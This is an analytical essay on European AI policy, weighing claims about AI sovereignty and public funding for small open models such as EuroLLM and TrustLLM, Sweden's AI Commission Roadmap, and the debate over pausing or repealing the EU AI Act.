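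A small European model could therefore be a good choice for translating a patient leaflet, and perhaps for drafting hospital discharge letters. But Felländer-Tsai and colleagues cite a study of discharge letters that used ChatGPT-4, a closed American model, and they give no evidence that a small open model would do as well.

The strongest models for the hardest work, such as advanced programming or finding security flaws, are American, and a model of EuroLLM's size can't replace them. DW quotes Lennart Kuhn of the German research centre DFKI, who argues that transparency, legal compliance and control over data and infrastructure matter more than overtaking the United States. That is reasonable for a hospital with sensitive records and routine tasks. But the article's third step still fails, because Europe would have nothing to switch to in the areas where it depends most on American companies.

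A hospital can also take the cheaper option of downloading Qwen and running it on its own computers. Its patient data stays there, and nobody in China can switch the model off. It can do the same with a model from Mistral, which is European. Local control alone is therefore not enough to justify public money. The case is stronger for funding what these models lack, such as open training data, good coverage of small languages, and some assurance that the next version will also be free to download.

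### What "sovereignty" would require

The article doesn't define AI sovereignty. It mentions ownership of models, chips and computing power, as well as understanding, European values and data protection. These goals require different spending. A government that wants European chips must build an industry, whereas one that wants patient data to stay in hospitals may need only local servers and a downloaded model.

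None of the projects is sovereign if sovereignty means that Europeans make every part. EuroLLM's developers used Nvidia's training software and trained the model partly on text generated by Chinese and American models. The Soofi team adopted an Nvidia design and used 512 Nvidia processors. Heintz takes part in a Swedish effort to achieve "sovereign AI" for which Nvidia provides software and expertise, according to NAISS (2025), the Swedish supercomputing organisation. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies for the gigafactories.

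Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* suggests a more useful definition of sovereignty: the ability to keep critical capabilities running under stress, rather than self-sufficiency. Funders can check for this. If an American supplier cut Europe off, a service that sends its questions to that supplier's model would stop at once, while a hospital running EuroLLM on its own computers would have trouble only when it needed new chips. By this standard, small open models do fairly well even if they depend on foreign parts, and the first priority is to find the essential services that have no fallback.

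Without such a definition, almost any spending can count as spending on sovereignty. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) describes how EU policy language has shifted from ethics and rights to sovereignty. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) argues that the Commission includes money it has already committed in the totals it announces, so a larger total does not necessarily mean a larger budget.

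### His stake in the funding

Heintz has a professional interest in all three proposals. He leads TrustLLM, he holds a grant for work on compliance, and his university hosts an AI Factory. He also credited his Adra working group with a new funding call in the digital part of Horizon Europe, the research programme that paid for TrustLLM. He didn't name the call when he told WASP about it, and there is no evidence that it funded TrustLLM.

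Saba and Marino, who declare no competing interests, also want public investment in open European models. But someone without a stake should still check the claims behind the case for funding, especially that small models are competitive and that underfunding is what holds them back. A good first step would be an outside evaluation of TrustLLM, now finished, to establish how good its final models are and whether any hospital, company or public agency uses them.

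## Whether EU rules hold back innovation

The 2026 article on European AI attributes Europe's weakness in the field to underfunding and fragmentation, not the AI Act. The Roadmap, which Heintz signed two years earlier, is more critical of EU rules. Swedish politicians and business groups have since gone further in their criticism.

### The Roadmap's proposals on EU rules

In the Roadmap's introduction, the Swedish AI Commission called it problematic that EU rules on AI and data had delayed or cancelled the launch of several AI services. It also warned that American and Chinese companies own the ten largest AI platforms in the EU, which leaves Europeans vulnerable. It argued that Sweden should therefore build its own capability in key areas while keeping its access to foreign technology, constantly balancing the two.

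A later chapter explains why access matters by dividing the production of AI into five steps: basic research, computing infrastructure, trained models, platforms and tools, and use. The last two steps create the most value. The United States and China dominate the first steps, which need a great deal of capital. A small country does best by applying AI, so it needs the newest tools as soon as others have them. The Swedish AI Commission thought that even a six-month wait could do serious damage, especially to start-ups that must grow quickly, but it didn't estimate the loss.

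It offered two examples of restricted access. Google left out the EU when it launched its Gemini model in December 2023. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its latest multimodal model, which handles sound and images as well as text, in Europe because the rules were too unpredictable.

The AI Act was not yet in force on either occasion. A company may hold back a product because of a coming law, but laws already in force are at least as plausible a cause. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes such delays to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but this is an assertion, not the finding of a study. A company that wants lighter rules also has a reason to blame regulation for a decision it made on other grounds.

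The Swedish AI Commission discussed the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, together when it described the uncertainty that companies face. Many companies didn't know what data they could use to develop AI, or whether they could lawfully use American cloud services. Several organisations also told the Commission that Sweden applies such rules more rigidly than many other EU countries. Sweden could fix this without changing EU law.

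The chapter on international positions contains most of the proposals. Its general principle is that regulation must not hamper European competitiveness "unless there are very strong reasons". Swedish negotiators should try to ensure that:

- EU rules don't unduly weaken European companies, for example by denying them the latest technology from outside the EU
- the burden on businesses is no heavier than necessary, and companies find it easy to do the right thing
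- member states apply the rules in the same way, especially the GDPR
- the EU finds common solutions on copyright and generative AI
- Swedish views reach the European Commission before it presents a formal proposal.

The Swedish AI Commission also wanted more Swedes in the AI Office. By its count, Swedes held 2.0% of posts in the European Commission, compared with the 2.7% that Sweden's population would justify.

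Neither chapter proposes delaying or repealing the AI Act, and both describe some benefits of regulation. Rules can build trust, and a common EU law spares companies from dealing with different national laws, which may determine whether a company grows in Europe or moves to the United States. Someone could therefore support both the Act and these proposals without contradiction. The exact wording is also not very reliable, because the English edition is largely a machine translation with little human editing.

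### Whose view the Roadmap expresses

The people who signed the Roadmap had very different interests. Börje Ekholm, who led the telecoms company Ericsson and has publicly criticised EU rules, signed as one of seven high-level experts. The chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, told the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet that it was too early for AI-specific legislation, which could hold back development. The consultancy Capgemini, which reports the interview, thought instead that the Act could encourage innovation.

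The Roadmap is milder than its chairman's remark. Perhaps the members compromised or saw little point in reopening a law the EU had just adopted. There is no record of who wanted the complaint about delayed launches included, so it could have come from Heintz, Ekholm or the secretariat.

Heintz has presented the document as shared work. During his visit to Brazil, he told O Mundo Diplomático that his focus was the roadmap "we developed" in the Swedish AI Commission.

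Heintz's most direct statement on the subject is still from 2023, when he said Europe must lead through innovation and "not only through regulation". The word "only" means he was asking for innovation in addition to rules, not for fewer rules. He has no known public comments on Sweden's later call for a grace period or on the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Sweden's call for a pause

In June 2025, seven months after the Roadmap, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for the AI Act to be paused, a step the Roadmap had not proposed. He told parliament that the Act was an example of "confusing" EU regulation because it would take effect before common standards existed, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* His office confirmed that he would raise a pause with other EU leaders that week. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause;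 EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) reports that he was the first head of government to call for one.

In July he wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. His requests included a grace period for the Act, attention to overlapping rules and reform of the telecoms sector (MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025)). European technology executives, founders and investors had already cited him in their own call for a pause until the law was clear (MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025)).

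When the European Commission proposed a delay that November, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise welcomed it in *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), saying that the rules must be workable before they start. But its representative Adam Ack warned companies not to stop preparing, because those that had already mapped their AI systems would, he said, be in the best position once the rules applied.

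The Swedish government used the Roadmap as a basis for *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026). The strategy goes further than the Roadmap on timing, saying that Sweden will push for no new EU AI legislation until the right standards are in place. It also supports regulatory sandboxes and warns against unnecessarily detailed EU guidelines. In the foreword, Kristersson and the minister for public administration, Erik Slottner, credit Swedish proposals with influencing the EU's simplification package. They may be right, but other governments and many companies wanted the same changes, and the standards were late regardless of what Sweden did.

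The Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, did not satisfy everyone in Swedish industry. In *Reducing double regulation of AI boosts Europe's competitiveness*, Fredrik Sand of TechSverige, an association of technology companies, welcomed the removal of duplicate rules (Sand, 2026). But he wrote that the situation was still unclear for medical technology and radio equipment, and that removing duplicates might not count as true simplification.

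### Delay or repeal?

The best argument for delay is that the standards are missing. If nobody has settled how to measure the accuracy of a high-risk system, a provider can't know whether its system is accurate enough. It must pay advisers to guess or keep the product off the market. Such costs hit small companies hardest because they vary little with company size. If documenting one system costs €200,000, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company with sales of €2 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of €1 billion.

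The technology lobby group CCIA Europe made a similar argument about general-purpose models in 2025. Its senior vice president, Daniel Friedlaender, warned that "critical parts" were still missing only weeks before the rules were to apply, according to the American radio station KFGO. The EU had planned to publish some of the guidance in early May, three months before the start date, but missed that deadline.

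This argument is valid only until the standards are available. Delay also means that people rejected by a faulty recruitment system must wait longer for protection, and that companies that prepared on time lose their advantage.

The case for repeal needs a different argument, because standards can't fix a badly designed law. Erixon, who wants to replace the Act, draws on a newspaper interview with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal. Mazzini criticised the Act's structure, especially the part on general-purpose models, and said that ChatGPT had made many in the EU panic. Erixon writes that he has raised the same concerns, as have others since the debate took off four or five years earlier. In ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), Philip Meissner, a professor of management, judges the Act by its results: "It has not made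 Europe stronger in AI." But that was only one of the Act's purposes, and a law that prevented serious harm could be worth having even if it left the industry no stronger.

Repeal would also bring back some of the uncertainty that its supporters dislike. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. If a replacement took as long, companies wouldn't know what to design for in the meantime, and member states might write their own rules.

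### How regulation could help

Regulation may support innovation by making customers more willing to buy, as Heintz's TAILOR network argued. It may also make the future easier to predict. In April 2026 Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, rejected the claim that EU rules stifle innovation. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), Europe hopes to attract investment with rules that may be stricter but are stable and the same in every member state. By contrast, almost 40 US states have their own AI rules, according to the forum post on the Act.

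This argument would be stronger if the EU had kept to its timetable. It moved the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems only days before it arrived, which gave little notice to any company that had planned for that date. The rules will also be the same across the EU only if national authorities apply them in the same way, and the complaints about Swedish rigidity suggest that they don't always.

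The 2025 position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* argues more broadly that good regulation is the foundation of innovation, drawing on aviation, medicines and welfare systems. It presents the AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily steer a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many people and companies depend on it for change to be easy. The Act is meant to address this by setting strict rules early for a limited number of risky uses.

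The comparison with aviation shows that an industry can innovate under strict rules, but not that the EU's AI rules help innovation. Aircraft inspectors also have established tests for whether a wing is strong enough, while the standards for high-risk AI are unfinished.

### What slows European AI?

The central disagreement is whether the Act itself slows European AI, or whether capital, computing power and fragmented markets matter more. The timing favours the second explanation for today's gap, because the gap opened before the Act became law in 2024. The Roadmap summarises a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who found that real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as fast in the United States as in Europe since 2000. He attributed much of the underlying productivity gap to the technology sector. EU companies received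 6% of the investment in leading AI start-ups, against 61% for American companies and 17% for Chinese ones.

Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) call the focus on AI rules a "red herring". They accept that European bureaucracy holds back start-ups, but treat this as separate from AI regulation. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, so his defence of the Act is unsurprising. Sten Tamkivi's support is more telling, because he invests in start-ups and would gain from lighter rules if rules were the main obstacle.

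EU law alone doesn't explain the differences between member states either. In the 2024 edition of the Global AI Index, a ranking by Tortoise Media, Sweden came 25th in the world and only tenth in the EU, behind Finland and Denmark, which have the same EU laws. The Swedish AI Commission put much of the blame on weak political leadership in Sweden. Yet Sand writes that Sweden has the second-highest share of companies using AI in Europe. But the comparison within the EU can't show what the EU as a whole loses to the United States.

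Capital and regulation aren't fully separate causes. An investor who expects a start-up to spend heavily on lawyers will offer it less money. Meyers (2025), of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a growing perception that the quality of EU law-making has declined, and notes that Draghi's report also called for simpler digital rules. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis* lists among its priorities both more capital for growing companies and consistent rules that don't become a barrier for small ones.

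The most direct evidence comes from interviews with people who have to comply with the rules, conducted for the 2025 white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. The interviews lasted between 38 and 55 minutes, and one participant answered in writing instead. The researchers prepared interview guides and a dossier on each organisation in advance.

The participants worried most about overlaps in EU law, especially between the Act and the rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized companies often struggled to work out which rules applied to a product and how to show they complied with all of them. The full study, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, recommends clearer responsibilities and more consistent procedures, and stresses in its preface that this does not mean deregulation.

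Interviews like these are a good way to find out what kind of difficulty companies have. They can't show how common it is, which would take a survey of a representative sample. They also can't show how many products the high-risk rules have delayed, since those rules didn't yet apply. People who expect a burden may overestimate it or fail to foresee the worst parts.

Better evidence should emerge after December 2027, when the rules for Annex III uses start. Researchers could then compare investment and product launches in recruitment software, which the Act treats as high-risk, with those in similar business software that it largely leaves alone. If recruitment software fell behind in Europe but not in the United States, that would suggest the Act was responsible. For now, the evidence supports fixing the overlaps more clearly than scrapping the Act, and it gives little reason to expect that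 lighter rules alone would close the gap.

### Access to foreign AI and the fear of dependence

The Roadmap and the 2026 article seem to pull in opposite directions. The Swedish AI Commission feared that Europeans would get American tools too late. Felländer-Tsai and colleagues fear that Europe is "quietly sleepwalking into digital dependency", and want universities, small companies and public bodies to be able to work "without begging for API access from foreign platforms". (An API is the connection through which customers send requests to a model on someone else's computers.)

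The two aims are compatible in principle. A hospital can use an American model for routine drafting and keep a local one as a backup. The Roadmap also supports building European capability, and names open models for European languages as an area where Sweden has already shown leadership. Neither text recommends a race to build the largest models.

The Swedish AI Commission proposed that the state negotiate terms with suppliers and offer everyone in Sweden free access to a selection of AI services. Since most such tools are American, public money would probably go to American companies and accustom millions of people to their products. The Roadmap notes that a platform becomes more valuable as more people use it. That is a reason to want access now, but it also makes it harder to leave the platform later.

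The goals of getting access to foreign products and keeping a strong negotiating position conflict most sharply over regulation. If the EU relaxes a rule each time a foreign company withholds a product, the company learns that withholding works. Europe would then get the products, but on the supplier's terms, which is close to the weak negotiating position Heintz and his co-authors describe. Their response is to build compliance tools into European models rather than ask for lighter rules.

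A government can reduce the conflict by asking why a product is late. If two EU laws require the same document in different forms, removing one requirement does the public no harm. But if a company refuses to let anyone test a dangerous model, earlier access would mean giving up the protection the law exists to provide. The Government Offices of Sweden want to reduce digital vulnerability and keep access to foreign platforms, but the strategy doesn't set a priority for cases where Sweden can't have both.
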